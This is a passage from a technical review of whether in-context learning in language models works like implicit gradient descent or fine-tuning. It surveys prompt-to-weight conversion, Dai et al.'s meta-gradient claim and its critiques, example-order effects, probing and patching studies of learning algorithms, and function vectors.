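If a prompt acted like fine-tuning, a single change to the weights should be able to replace it for all queries. For the two queries above, adding the matrix [[0, 2], [1, 0]] to W works, because the combined matrix gives (2, 1) for both. But if a third query gives (1, 1) without the context and (1, 2) with it, the correct result is (2, 2), while the combined matrix gives (4, 2). In general, one matrix can match as many independent queries as the vectors have dimensions. With more queries than that, it usually can't match them all exactly.

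Linear attention is an exception. For a query vector q, the context adds Σ vⱼ(kⱼᵀq) to the output, which equals (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)·q. The matrix in brackets does not depend on the query, which is why von Oswald and colleagues' layer can apply the same gradient step to every new input. Softmax attention divides by a total that changes with the query, so the context's effect no longer reduces to a fixed matrix in this way. Even for linear attention, *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (2024) found no general way to put the prompt into the existing attention weights. The conversion required adding a bias term to the architecture.

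For ordinary language models, Dherin and colleagues proposed a fixed "thought patch" that fits the separate updates as closely as possible, and tried it on linear regression. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, developed the method for Gemma 3 1B. They run the model on about ten examples with and without an instruction, and record how the attention outputs differ in each layer. The average difference becomes a change to the bias or its equivalent, and a least-squares fit gives the changes to the input matrices. The result is a sum of rank-one matrices and can have a much higher rank. These are some of their scores in per cent, where the translation scores measure similarity of meaning:

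| Task | Prompt | Fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words into English | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words into English | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a word in a made-up dictionary of 32 entries | 100 | 91 |

Gemma could already add, multiply and translate, so for those tasks the patch only had to indicate what to do. The dictionary is a better test because its contents were new to the model. The patch worked well on questions that used the phrasings it was calculated from, but it had stored responses to those phrasings more than the dictionary itself. When Mazzawi and colleagues asked for the same entries in different words, accuracy fell from 91% to 42.7%, and even with only four entries it fell from 100% to 83.3%.

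The good results would not show that the model fine-tunes itself either, because an outside program calculated the patch. That program went through the examples using a step size and a least-squares solver, and it needed the prompted model's activations as a target.

A single rank-one change did much worse in a test by Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They tested Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on six tasks such as giving antonyms, past tenses and French translations. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model averaged 89% correct. With no examples and a fixed version of Dherin and colleagues' update, it averaged 13%, with 59% on capitals and 0% on translation and arithmetic. They tuned only the layer and strength of the update, so a more careful version might do better. A rank-one change that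 they found by gradient descent scored 88%, so the low rank was not the obstacle.

*Cartridges* (2025) also uses training to replace a prompt, swapping a long document for key and value vectors that the model attends to as if they came from earlier text. On a translation test, these vectors did better than a low-rank weight change that used the same amount of memory. They scored 33.5 when trained to imitate the model's predictions with the document in its prompt, and 24.9 when trained to predict the next token. *Where Should a Document Live* (2026) reports that imitation also did better for low-rank weight changes in Qwen3-8B, by almost 4 points on average. These results are mild evidence against the idea that reading a text has the same effect as fine-tuning on it with the usual next-token loss. If it did, imitating the prompted model should bring no advantage.

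### The same answers from different computations

Skianis and Likas were mainly interested in weight changes written by other AI systems. They let strong models such as Claude Fable 5.1 read and overwrite the small model's weights without gradients. Most of the strong models measured how the 16 examples shifted the small model's activations at the last token of the prompt, then wrote this shift into the small model's weights, often with units that switch it on when the prompt has the expected format.

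The edited models were hard to tell apart from those trained by gradient descent. They gave the same output as the model with examples in its prompt on 83 to 85% of test items, compared with 81 to 83% for the fine-tuned models. On items that the prompted model got wrong, the edited models made the same mistake 12 to 20% of the time and the fine-tuned ones 13 to 18%. The activation changes in both kinds of model were about equally similar to those caused by the examples. The researchers could establish what the editors had done only by reading the weights.

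The difference appeared when the researchers reworded the same tasks as questions and answers. The model still got 89% right with examples in its prompt, compared with 48% with the rank-one change found by gradient descent and 13% with Fable 5.1's edits.

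## Do pre-trained language models learn from examples by gradient descent?

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) tested two pre-trained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, on ordinary language tasks. They concluded that such models implicitly fine-tune themselves on the examples in their prompt. An Alignment Forum post, *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, objects that von Oswald and colleagues studied small models trained on toy problems, while the transformer people want to understand is GPT, but this objection does not apply to the study by Dai, Sun and colleagues.

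### Attention rewritten as a weight update

Their argument starts from attention without the softmax. When examples precede a question, the attention output for a query vector q splits into a part from the question's own tokens and a part from the examples:

W_ZSL·q + Σ (W_V x′ᵢ)(W_K x′ᵢ)ᵀ·q = (W_ZSL + ΔW_ICL)·q

Here x′ᵢ is the vector at the i-th token of the examples, and W_ZSL is the matrix that attention would apply with no examples ("zero-shot"). Gradient descent on a linear layer changes its matrix by a sum of the same form, Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ, where eᵢ is the error on example i times the negative step size. Dai and colleagues therefore call the value vectors W_V x′ᵢ "meta-gradients".

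The two sums have the same form, but eᵢ is an error and W_V x′ᵢ need not be one. If a model with w = 3 reads `1 → 3`, its error is zero and gradient descent changes nothing, but the value vector for that example can still be nonzero. Von Oswald and colleagues chose W_V so that the values would be errors, whereas pretraining can produce any W_V. Every linear attention layer fits the equation, including one with random weights, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on the experiments.

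For these, Dai and colleagues used six classification tasks with up to 32 examples. They made fine-tuning resemble reading as closely as they could. They updated only the key and value matrices, and took one step per example in the order of the prompt. Even so, prompting worked much better. The smaller model averaged 55% with no examples, 64% after fine-tuning and 76% with the examples in its prompt. They then compared the two processes in four ways:

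| What the measure compares | GPT 1.3B | GPT 2.7B | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the answers corrected by fine-tuning that prompting also corrected | 85.6% | 89.4% | none |
| Direction in which the attention outputs changed | 0.186 | 0.225 | about 0 for random changes |
| Attention within the question | 0.442 | 0.434 | 0.338 and 0.355 before fine-tuning |
| Ranking of the example tokens by attention | 0.193 | 0.214 | about 0 for random rankings |

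The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because prompting also got most of the other questions right. On SST-2's film reviews, the smaller model with examples in its prompt correctly answered 92.7% of all questions and 91.8% of those that fine-tuning had corrected. The remaining measures, which would be 1 for a perfect match, show some resemblance if random changes are the right baseline.

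Dai and colleagues also modified attention by analogy with momentum, a technique that speeds up training by averaging recent gradients. They added a running average of the value vectors, which raised a small model's average accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7% when it was given examples. This is weak support for the theory, because the running average also gives more weight to recent text, which they note helps language models anyway.

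### Untrained networks with similar scores

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, used a more demanding baseline, a transformer with random weights. This network has not acquired in-context learning, so any similarity between its response to a prompt and its response to fine-tuning must come from the architecture or the measure. Across five tasks, the changes that prompting and fine-tuning made to attention output had an average similarity of 0.09 in both the trained and the untrained model. The similarity was 0.12 in an untrained model that kept the trained token vectors and normalisation layers. For attention within the question, similarity was higher in the trained model, at 0.22 against 0.15, although not on every task.

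They also found that the measure for attention outputs can be high even when the changes from prompting and fine-tuning are unrelated. Suppose the output without examples is a vector z of length 1, and prompting and fine-tuning add two unrelated random vectors, each of length √3. Both new outputs then have length about 2. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length 1 before subtracting, which halves the z component of the new outputs but leaves the old output unchanged. Subtracting the old output therefore leaves about −z/2 in both differences, and their similarity is about 0.25, higher than either average in the table. When Deutch and colleagues reran the comparison on the 1.3B model without this scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. The measure for attention within the question compared whole attention patterns, so a model that fine-tuning had barely changed could score well.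 The figures of 0.22 and 0.15 come from a corrected version that compares the changes in those patterns.

Their other objection is that information flows differently in a forward pass than in fine-tuning. In a forward pass, the output of layer 5 depends only on that layer and the ones before it. Fine-tuning updates layer 5 using an error that backpropagation carries down from the last layer. When a model processes its prompt, layer 5 cannot use that error because the model has not yet computed it.

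Deutch and colleagues designed a "layer-causal" variant of gradient descent. It applies the model's output matrix to the vector at each layer to get an early prediction of the next token, then uses the loss of that prediction to update that layer alone, one token at a time. On average across six tasks, this variant raised the similarity of the attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17 and the similarity of the changes in attention from 0.27 to 0.34. Both scores fell on AGNews, a set of news stories to sort by topic. The layer-causal gradients were also far larger, and they could not rule out that the gradients' size, rather than the better flow of information, raised the scores.

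The layer objection applies to a model that fine-tunes itself, which Deutch and colleagues call the "strong" correspondence, but not to a simulator such as TinT, which can use its own later layers for the auxiliary model's backward pass. Deutch and colleagues know of no evidence that real models simulate an auxiliary model in this way, but their measures could not have detected it.

### Prompting and fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B

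Shen and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the outputs of in-context learning and fine-tuning. They gave LLaMA-7B one, two, four or eight examples in its prompt from AGNews, SST-2, CB or RTE. The last two datasets ask whether one statement follows from another. They then fine-tuned the model on the same examples for 200 passes, computing the loss on the labels only, and tested it without the examples in the prompt.

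In one condition they updated the whole model. In two others they looked for an inner model. Nobody knew where it might be, so they made guesses based on the earlier constructions and probes, and updated the value matrix of a single layer, either one of the last four or one in the middle. They compared the results on three measures:

- Accuracy, which counted an answer only if the correct label was the most probable token in the entire vocabulary.
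- Token overlap, the share of the ten most probable tokens that two models have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity, which also compares the probabilities of the shared tokens.

On all three, prompting differed clearly from every kind of fine-tuning. The outputs from two prompts with the same examples in different orders were more similar than the outputs from a prompted model and a fine-tuned one. The gap on AGNews was about the same in GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which have between 1.5 and 6 billion parameters.

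Accuracy generally rose faster with more examples in the prompt than with more examples in fine-tuning. Fine-tuning needed far more data to reach comparable accuracy:

| Accuracy after fine-tuning on | AGNews | SST-2 | RTE | CB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 examples | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| 512 examples | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

Shen and colleagues infer that the prompted model probably recognises the task and uses what it learned in pre-training. That is plausible, but the fine-tuned models were a weak baseline. SST-2 and RTE have only two labels, so a score below 0.5 means that the model often predicted a word that was neither label. Two hundred passes over eight examples can also easily cause overfitting, whereas TinT takes at most four steps. A procedure that has to fit into a forward pass would resemble brief training more than training to convergence.

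The overlap scores have a similar weakness. Shen and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with each other, using different points in training and different step sizes, and most pairs had little overlap. Low overlap with the prompted model therefore doesn't by itself show that prompting differs from gradient descent.

On each dataset, one of the fine-tuning variants nearly matched the accuracy of prompting when both used a single example. Shen and colleagues don't consider the two equivalent, because the closest variant changed from dataset to dataset, the output probabilities still differed greatly, and a second example typically helped prompting much more than fine-tuning.

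They concede that a universal equivalence "may be too strong" a hypothesis. A more reasonable hypothesis might limit the equivalence to certain tasks or numbers of examples, but they did not know which restrictions to propose. They also could not search all the possible inner models. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis and do not claim to have refuted it.

### Sparse constructions and dense weights

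Shen and colleagues also compared the weights in von Oswald and colleagues' construction with those in LLaMA and GPT-J. In the construction, the key and query matrices contain ones for the entries of x and zeros everywhere else. If x and y each have 4,096 entries, LLaMA-7B's vector size, each matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 entries and only 4,096 of them are ones, so more than 99.99% are zero. About 75% of the value matrix would be zero. Shen and colleagues found that much lower proportions of the weights in LLaMA and GPT-J were close to zero.

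This shows that the models do not contain the construction as written. But whether a matrix is sparse depends on the coordinates. The two-dimensional key matrix from the construction is [[1, 0], [0, 0]]. If the network stores the same vectors rotated by 45 degrees, the matrix becomes [[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], which does the same computation but has no zeros. There is no particular reason to expect training to give x and y separate coordinates, so a network could carry out the gradient step with dense weights.

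Shen and colleagues make a related argument. Between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps, GPT-J's weights kept changing while its in-context learning stayed about as good. They take this as evidence against an account that requires one specific set of weights. This argument has the same limitation, because many sets of weights can implement the same algorithm, and GPT-J could have kept the same algorithm as its weights changed. They are right that a proof about one set of weights does not establish how GPT-J works at all these checkpoints.

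### The order of the examples

Their best-known argument does not require access to the weights. If in-context learning is equivalent to some algorithm, then reordering the examples must change the prompted model's output exactly as it changes the algorithm's. Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all the examples before each step, so their order does not affect its output, but it does affect a language model's. *Order Matters* (2025) recounts that reordering the examples changed GPT-3's accuracy by tens of percentage points, and that bad orders brought models close to random guessing on SST-2 and AGNews.

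The argument is valid, and it rules out full-batch gradient descent on the examples as an exact description of in-context learning. It does so for every possible inner model, wherever it might be. But it does not rule out gradient descent that updates after each example. Take y = w·x again, with w = 0, a step size of 0.5 and two conflicting examples, `1 → 3` and `1 → 5`:

| Procedure | w after each step | Prediction for x = 4 |
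|---|---|---|
| Both examples at once | 2 | 8 |
| `1 → 3`, then `1 → 5` | 1.5, 3.25 | 13 |
| `1 → 5`, then `1 → 3` | 2.5, 2.75 | 11 |

Deutch and colleagues make this reply and point out that Dai and colleagues had already fine-tuned on one example at a time. Akyürek and colleagues' construction also uses single examples. The attention mask of a GPT-style model also causes order effects, because under the mask, stacked gradient-descent layers correct early examples with less information than later ones. If such a model runs gradient descent, its results should therefore depend somewhat on order.

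Shen and colleagues anticipated part of this reply and measured how much LLaMA-7B's output probabilities varied when they put eight AGNews examples in ten different orders. The probabilities varied more with prompting than with fine-tuning by stochastic gradient descent or Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts its step sizes. This held for batches of one, two and four examples, and the same pattern appeared in Qwen-7B and GPT-J.

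But the fine-tuned models were evaluated only every 20 passes through the examples, and the effect of order shrank as training went on. A large network can fit all eight examples, so after many passes it matters less which came first. A model that reads its prompt once is more like a network after one pass, when order should matter most. The measurements are evidence against the optimizers and inner models tested, at those stages of training, but they provide little evidence about whether a language model trains some other inner model, not yet located, in a single pass.

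The effect of example order also depends on the task and the number of examples. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) measured accuracy over five random orders of the same examples. As the number of examples grew, the variation in accuracy stayed low on ordinary tasks but increased on reasoning tasks, whose examples included worked solutions. The paper takes this as a sign that the examples work as a learning signal. A learner that updates after every example could behave this way, but so could a model that imitates the solutions it read most recently.

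Distinguishing between such explanations requires an order of examples for which they predict different answers. Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) found one in *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*. They asked Llama 3 8B to sort pairs of numbers into two classes with meaningless names. When the examples strictly alternated between class 1 and class 2, always ending with class 2, the model put every pair it was tested on in class 1, even pairs that the prompt had labelled class 2. A learner that gave extra weight to recent examples should have favoured class 2, if anything. The model was continuing the pattern of labels and ignoring the numbers. More complicated patterns had little or no effect.

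### Newer and larger models

This experiment was part of a broader comparison of prompting and fine-tuning, in which Confavreux and colleagues used the same examples in the same order for both methods, up to 200 per class. A straight line separated the two classes, and the researchers could change its angle. They then asked the model about all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 to map what it had learned.

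Prompting and fine-tuning reached similar accuracy at similar speeds, so the accuracy gap Shen and colleagues found does not always occur. But the two methods produced different maps. With few examples, the prompted model tended to extend a label to other pairs that shared a number with an example. It also pulled the boundary towards the diagonal, as if the question were which number is larger. Fine-tuning pulled it less strongly. Prompting also produced these biases in Qwen3-8B and in Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters.

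In Llama 3 8B, fine-tuning collapsed the activations of the middle layers into two opposite directions, one for each class. When the examples were given in the prompt instead, the activations for different inputs stayed varied. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which makes only low-rank changes to the weights, reduced the collapse, but the result still resembled ordinary fine-tuning much more than prompting.

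*IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025), which shares two authors with the LLaMA-7B study, compared the attention outputs of prompted and fine-tuned Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with one to four billion parameters. The outputs were least alike in the middle layers, where one would expect a model to combine the examples to work out the task.

Mishra and colleagues then trained models to reproduce the activations of the prompted model before fine-tuning them on the labels. With four SST-2 examples, Qwen3-4B scored 85.4% when prompted, 65.2% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 90.4% with the additional training. There are evidently useful weights that make a model process a question more as if it had seen the examples, but ordinary gradient descent on the labels did not reach them.

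The newer tests therefore confirm that in-context learning in these models is not ordinary fine-tuning of the model itself, even when the two reach the same accuracy. None of the tests checks the activations for a smaller auxiliary model, so they do not settle whether language models fine-tune such a model internally.

### Do larger errors cause larger updates?

Another approach is to test whether worse predictions lead to larger updates, as they would under gradient descent wherever the inner model was. Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?*, looked for this in structural priming, the tendency to reuse a sentence structure one has just encountered. English speakers can say "The doctor gave the judge a book" or "The doctor gave a book to the judge". The verb "give" favours the first form, so the second is more surprising and should have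 a larger effect on the next sentence.

Fine-tuning models on a single sentence produced the effect, as expected under gradient descent. Putting the sentence in the prompt also produced it, to varying degrees, and the effect was stronger in larger models, from GPT-2 up to GPT-3. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is error-driven in this case.

The inference relies on an assumption, taken from research on humans, that only error-driven learning produces this effect. A system that weighs hypotheses by Bayes' rule can also change its expectations more after surprising evidence, without taking any gradient steps. Gradient descent is also only one kind of error-driven learning, as the paper acknowledges.

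A follow-up by the same researchers, *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (Zhou, McCoy and Frank, 2026), weakens the case further. They averaged activations from Llama models that had read sentences of one structure, and added the result to the activations of a model reading a new sentence on its own. This made the model favour that structure. The added vectors contained information about how unexpected the original sentences had been, but adding vectors from more unexpected sentences did not produce larger shifts. A probe alone would have suggested error-driven learning. The model may still use the error through some other pathway when it reads the full prompt.

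Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, separated an error-driven effect from another effect of the same sentence, using open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", a reader first takes "the deer" as the object of "hunted", and "ran" shows that this is wrong. A model that learns from this error should expect an object less strongly in the next sentence of this kind. Ding measured how unexpected later sentences were to the models and found this adaptation, which was larger when "ran" was more unexpected. To test whether the error caused the adaptation, Ding kept the beginning of the sentence fixed and varied only the continuation. More unexpected continuations strengthened the adaptation in three models and had almost no effect in two others.

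The mistaken reading also persisted. Models became more likely to supply an object when they continued a new fragment such as "While the nurse washed". This increase was about three quarters as large as the one after a sentence in which the deer really was the object. It grew with how strongly the model had first expected an object, and learning from the error would have reduced it.

Ding separated the two with activation patching, replacing the activations at "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted", which prevents the misreading. In the 32- and 70-billion-parameter models, this removed almost all of the second effect. Replacing the activations at "ran into the woods" left it largely intact. The later text depended on activations that the model had computed before it encountered the error.

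## Which learning procedures have been found inside pre-trained models?

Comparing prompting with fine-tuning tests only one candidate learning procedure, gradient descent. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared several algorithms on a single task, predicting the next symbol from a hidden Markov model. They then searched a language model's activations for traces of the algorithms that fitted best. This is a different group from the Dai and colleagues who compared prompting with fine-tuning.

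### Predicting a process with hidden states

A hidden Markov model moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and produces a visible symbol at each step. Suppose there are two states. In state 1 the symbol is `a` 80% of the time and `b` otherwise, and in state 2 the probabilities are reversed. After each symbol, the process stays in its current state with 90% probability.

For someone who knows these numbers, the best prediction after `a a a b` is another `a`, with a probability of 55%, because the three `a`s suggest state 1 and a single `b` is weak evidence that the state has changed. A "bigram" predictor, which uses only the last symbol, gives `a` a probability of 36%, because `b` usually follows `b`.

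A language model reading such a sequence has to learn the probabilities from the sequence and keep track of the hidden state. Only the first is learning in the sense meant here.

Dai, Gao and colleagues used processes with four hidden states. They created 75 configurations by varying how randomly the state changes, how noisy the symbols are, and whether there are two, four or eight symbols. They tested 12 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on sequences of up to 4,096 symbols. As the sequences got longer, the models' predictions generally approached those of an ideal predictor that knows the true probabilities. The Qwen models did so most consistently, while the OLMo models got worse again beyond about 1,000 symbols. Most models failed on the easiest configuration, in which the symbol never changes.

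The researchers then compared the models with four kinds of algorithm:

| Algorithm | How it predicts | How it compares with the models |
|---|---|---|
| Linear n-gram | Adds up a contribution from each of the last n symbols | Improves gradually, as they do, though one of three versions never catches up |
| Non-linear n-gram | Uses what followed the same combination of n symbols earlier | Improves gradually |
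| Spectral | Tracks the hidden state using counts of single symbols, pairs and triples | Needs longer sequences |
| Baum–Welch | Estimates the hidden process's probabilities by repeated passes through the sequence | Predicts well from very short sequences, unlike the models |

No algorithm matched the models in every configuration. Dai, Gao and colleagues ruled out only a version of Baum–Welch that was given the number of hidden states, which the language models did not know. Their comparison therefore does not rule out iterative methods in general. All this evidence comes from observing the models' behaviour.

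They also proved that a transformer could run any of the three remaining kinds. A small transformer trained on a single hidden Markov model did learn an n-gram predictor, with its attention mostly on the last six symbols. But it could memorise the probabilities during training, so it didn't need to learn them from each sequence.

### What the patches changed

Dai, Gao and colleagues examined the pre-trained model Qwen-3-1.7B, which has 28 layers. At each layer, they reduced the activations to the directions in which they varied most, usually eight, and fitted a linear probe to read out a quantity from one of the algorithms. They then patched the model on pairs of sequences for which that quantity implied different answers. While the model processed one sequence, they changed its activations at the last position so that the probe would read the other sequence's value.

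The experiments focused on two configurations. In one, as in the example above, the hidden state changes slowly and the symbols are noisy. In the other, the state changes quickly but the last symbol nearly identifies it. The bigram prediction was easy to read out in both. Patching it changed the output in the second configuration but had almost no effect in the first, where a good predictor needs more than one symbol. Patching the prediction of a linear n-gram predictor with a four-symbol window had strong effects in both, which made it the best causal match among the algorithms. In the first configuration, the model's predictions also converged to those of the linear n-gram predictor within 64 symbols, while the bigram and spectral predictions still differed from the model's after 4,096.

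Information that a probe could read did not always affect the output. In the slow, noisy configuration, a probe could read the ideal estimate of the hidden state from the first three layers, but replacing the whole vector at the probed position did not change the prediction as expected. Later layers could probably recompute the state from the earlier positions, which were still intact. In OLMo-2-1B, a probe could also read the estimate, but no patch at any layer changed the prediction as expected. The test compares the patched output with the ideal prediction, so a model that predicts poorly will fail it however complete the patch is. The result therefore means that OLMo did not use information in its activations that would have improved its predictions.

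Dai, Gao and colleagues conclude that language models learn "finite-window, gradient-descent-like approximations" and do not perform optimal, iterative inference. The patches show that the model uses more than the last symbol when the task requires it, which a probe alone could not have shown. It is harder to establish whether the window is finite. In the example, the ideal probability of another `a` after `a a a b` stays between 51% and 56% whatever came before those four symbols, so a window of four and full tracking of the state would give nearly the same probability. Patching the four to six positions before the last one was often enough to transfer the model's estimate of the state, but activations at those positions can also summarise everything before them.

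The evidence that the procedure is "gradient-descent-like" is weaker. The researchers patched the n-gram algorithm's prediction for the next symbol. A network's late layers must represent its coming answer somehow, and changing that representation will change the output no matter which procedure produced it. An n-gram predictor learns weights, which set how much each recent symbol counts. The researchers probed for these weights and could partly recover them, but did not patch them. Recovering them is also fairly easy, because every sequence in a test came from the same hidden Markov model and the weights differed only through chance. Moreover, the researchers had calculated the weights by ridge regression, which solves for them directly instead of through gradient descent steps. An appendix repeats the patching with predictors trained by gradient descent, but again patches their predictions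 and not their steps. The study is good causal evidence about what information Qwen uses, but it doesn't establish how the model learns which symbols matter.

### An error signal in Llama 3 70B

A learning rule that works by correcting errors should leave those errors somewhere in the activations. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, looked for one such quantity in a much larger model. Temporal-difference learning is a standard method in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. It stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward for taking action a in state s, and corrects it after every action:

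δ = r + γ·max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α·δ

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ the next state, γ a discount on later rewards and α the step size. Suppose going left brings no immediate reward but leads to a room where the best action is worth 10. If Q for going left starts at 0 and γ is 0.9, the error δ is 9. With α = 0.1, the estimate rises to 0.9. For a learner that considers only immediate rewards, the error would be 0 and the estimate would not change.

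In the first task, Llama 3 70B had to choose left or right twice and received a reward only after the second choice. Over 30 rounds it often found the best choices, whereas the 8-billion-parameter version did no better than chance. A temporal-difference learner described the larger model's choices better than a learner that considered only immediate rewards, and far better than one that repeated earlier actions, though the evidence so far is only behavioural.

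Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on Llama, which are networks that reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active "features". In the 34th of Llama's 80 layers, one feature had a correlation of 0.58 with the error δ and jumped when the rewards changed unexpectedly. Switching it off made Llama's choices worse and less like those of a temporal-difference learner. Switching off the layer's feature with the lowest correlation to δ did not reduce this resemblance. Setting the δ-correlated feature to a large negative value also weakened the correlations of later features with Q and δ.

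Similar features appeared in two other tasks. In one, Llama predicted the moves of an agent in a 5 × 5 grid, and switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75, greatly reduced its accuracy. In the other, which had no rewards, Llama read a random walk through a network of named points and had to predict the next one. Its features correlated more strongly with the errors of a temporal-difference learner (0.60) than with how surprising each move was (0.18). Switching off the best-matching feature lowered accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. Even a perfect predictor would usually be wrong on this task, because the walk is random.

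This evidence comes closer to showing a learning procedure than the patches in Qwen, because the feature resembles the error that drives an update, and later features depended on it. But switching a feature off shows only that the model needs it. If the model uses temporal-difference learning, replacing the error of 9 in the example with an error of 4 should raise the estimate for going left to 0.4 instead of 0.9 and leave other estimates unchanged. Demircan and colleagues did not test this. They also acknowledge that they trained separate autoencoders for each task, studied one model, and do not know which circuit computes the error.

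Other studies disagree about how much rewards in a prompt matter. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) found attention heads in Qwen3-32B that attend more to earlier answers with high rewards, and others that attend more to answers with low ones. The study didn't intervene on the heads, so this evidence is correlational. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026), Kwon, Koh and colleagues gave six models their own earlier attempts and the rewards for them, on four benchmarks. Flipping, randomising or omitting the rewards barely changed how much the models improved, and scrambled attempts helped as much as real ones. In Demircan and colleagues' grid task, by contrast, randomising the rewards made Llama's predictions worse. Together, these two behavioural results suggest that a model may compute something like a reward error in a simple game without relying on it in more open-ended tasks.

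### Copying and function vectors

Researchers understand some simpler mechanisms much better. The best known is the induction head, which makes the model predict B after an A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that these heads are the main source of in-context learning. The evidence included interventions in small models, where removing the heads reduced the benefit of a longer context.

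Literal copying can't explain how a model completes the running example, `1 → 3, 2 → 6, 4 →`. At the last arrow, an induction head would copy what followed an earlier arrow, which is 3 or 6. To get 12, the model needs something that represents "multiply by three".

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found vectors inside models that represent a task demonstrated in the prompt. They averaged the outputs of a few attention heads over many prompts that demonstrated the same task, such as giving the opposite of a word. When they added the resulting vector to the model's activations on a prompt with no examples, the model carried out the task. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences unlike the original prompts. Hendel and colleagues found similar representations at about the same time and called them "task vectors".

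Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. They removed heads by replacing each head's output with an average. Removing function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy on tasks with ten examples. Removing induction heads also reduced accuracy, but when they spared those that also scored highly as function-vector heads, the effect in models with more than a billion parameters was about the same as removing random heads. Induction heads mattered more on the measure Olsson and colleagues had used, which was how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt also saw many heads begin as induction heads during training and later turn into function-vector heads, but never the reverse.

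These interventions show that a function vector affects the answer, but not how the model computes the vector. Both gradient descent on the examples and recognition of a familiar task would produce some representation of the task. Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, used causal interventions on five tasks to trace part of this computation in Gemma-2 2B. The lower layers build a representation of each example that takes earlier examples into account, and the model then combines these representations to infer the task. This process could be a learning algorithm that handles the examples together, but it does not require a series of provisional solutions.

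Researchers still disagree about how much copying can explain. Park and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B random walks through a 4 × 4 grid of unrelated words, and found that its activations for the words came to mirror the grid. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that copying earlier transitions is enough for the task, since words that follow each other in a walk are always neighbours, and reports that removing the induction heads substantially lowers performance. Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, then argued that the model uses both copying and a representation of the whole grid. They moved activations from a model that had read a grid walk into one that had read a walk around a ring of the same size. The second model favoured neighbours in the grid, including pairs that had never occurred together in its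 own prompt.

This test does not rule out copying. The first model had read 1,400 words of a walk through a grid with only 24 connections, so it had probably seen every pair many times. Its activations could have carried those transitions over. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' other intervention avoids part of this problem by adding a single average "grid minus ring" direction. This produced about 45% of the difference between the two graphs, but it was much less effective for pairs the model hadn't seen.

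### Recognising a task or learning it

Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that in-context learning is Bayesian inference over tasks learned during pretraining. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the idea as

p(y | x) ∝ ∫ p(y | c) p(x | c) p(c) dc

where x is the prompt, y the answer and c a possible task, or "concept". For `1 → 3`, both "add two" and "multiply by three" fit. The second example, `2 → 6`, rules out adding two. Min and colleagues' finding that random labels lower performance only slightly supports this view.

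Pan and colleagues divided in-context learning into task recognition, which means working out which answers are possible, such as "positive" and "negative", and task learning, which means working out from the examples which inputs go with which answer. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the attention heads responsible for each in Llama3-8B and several other models, the largest with 34 billion parameters. Averaged over seven datasets, removing the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama3-8B reduced the share of answers that were valid labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top 3% of learning heads left most answers valid but lowered accuracy by about 30%. When the researchers scrambled the letters of the example texts so that nothing could be learned from them, removing the learning heads had little effect.

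This is causal evidence that the two parts are separable, but it doesn't establish that the second part is learning in the ordinary sense. Llama can already classify a hostile film review as negative after pretraining, so a "learning" head might only be applying that ability to the new text. A stricter test uses answers that pretraining could not have supplied. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) used sums in which every answer is one too high, such as 3 + 3 = 7, which should be rare in any training text. Models picked up the rule of adding an extra 1 from examples. The study traced the parts of the model that add it using path patching, a form of activation patching that follows individual connections.

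### A lookup table in the prompt

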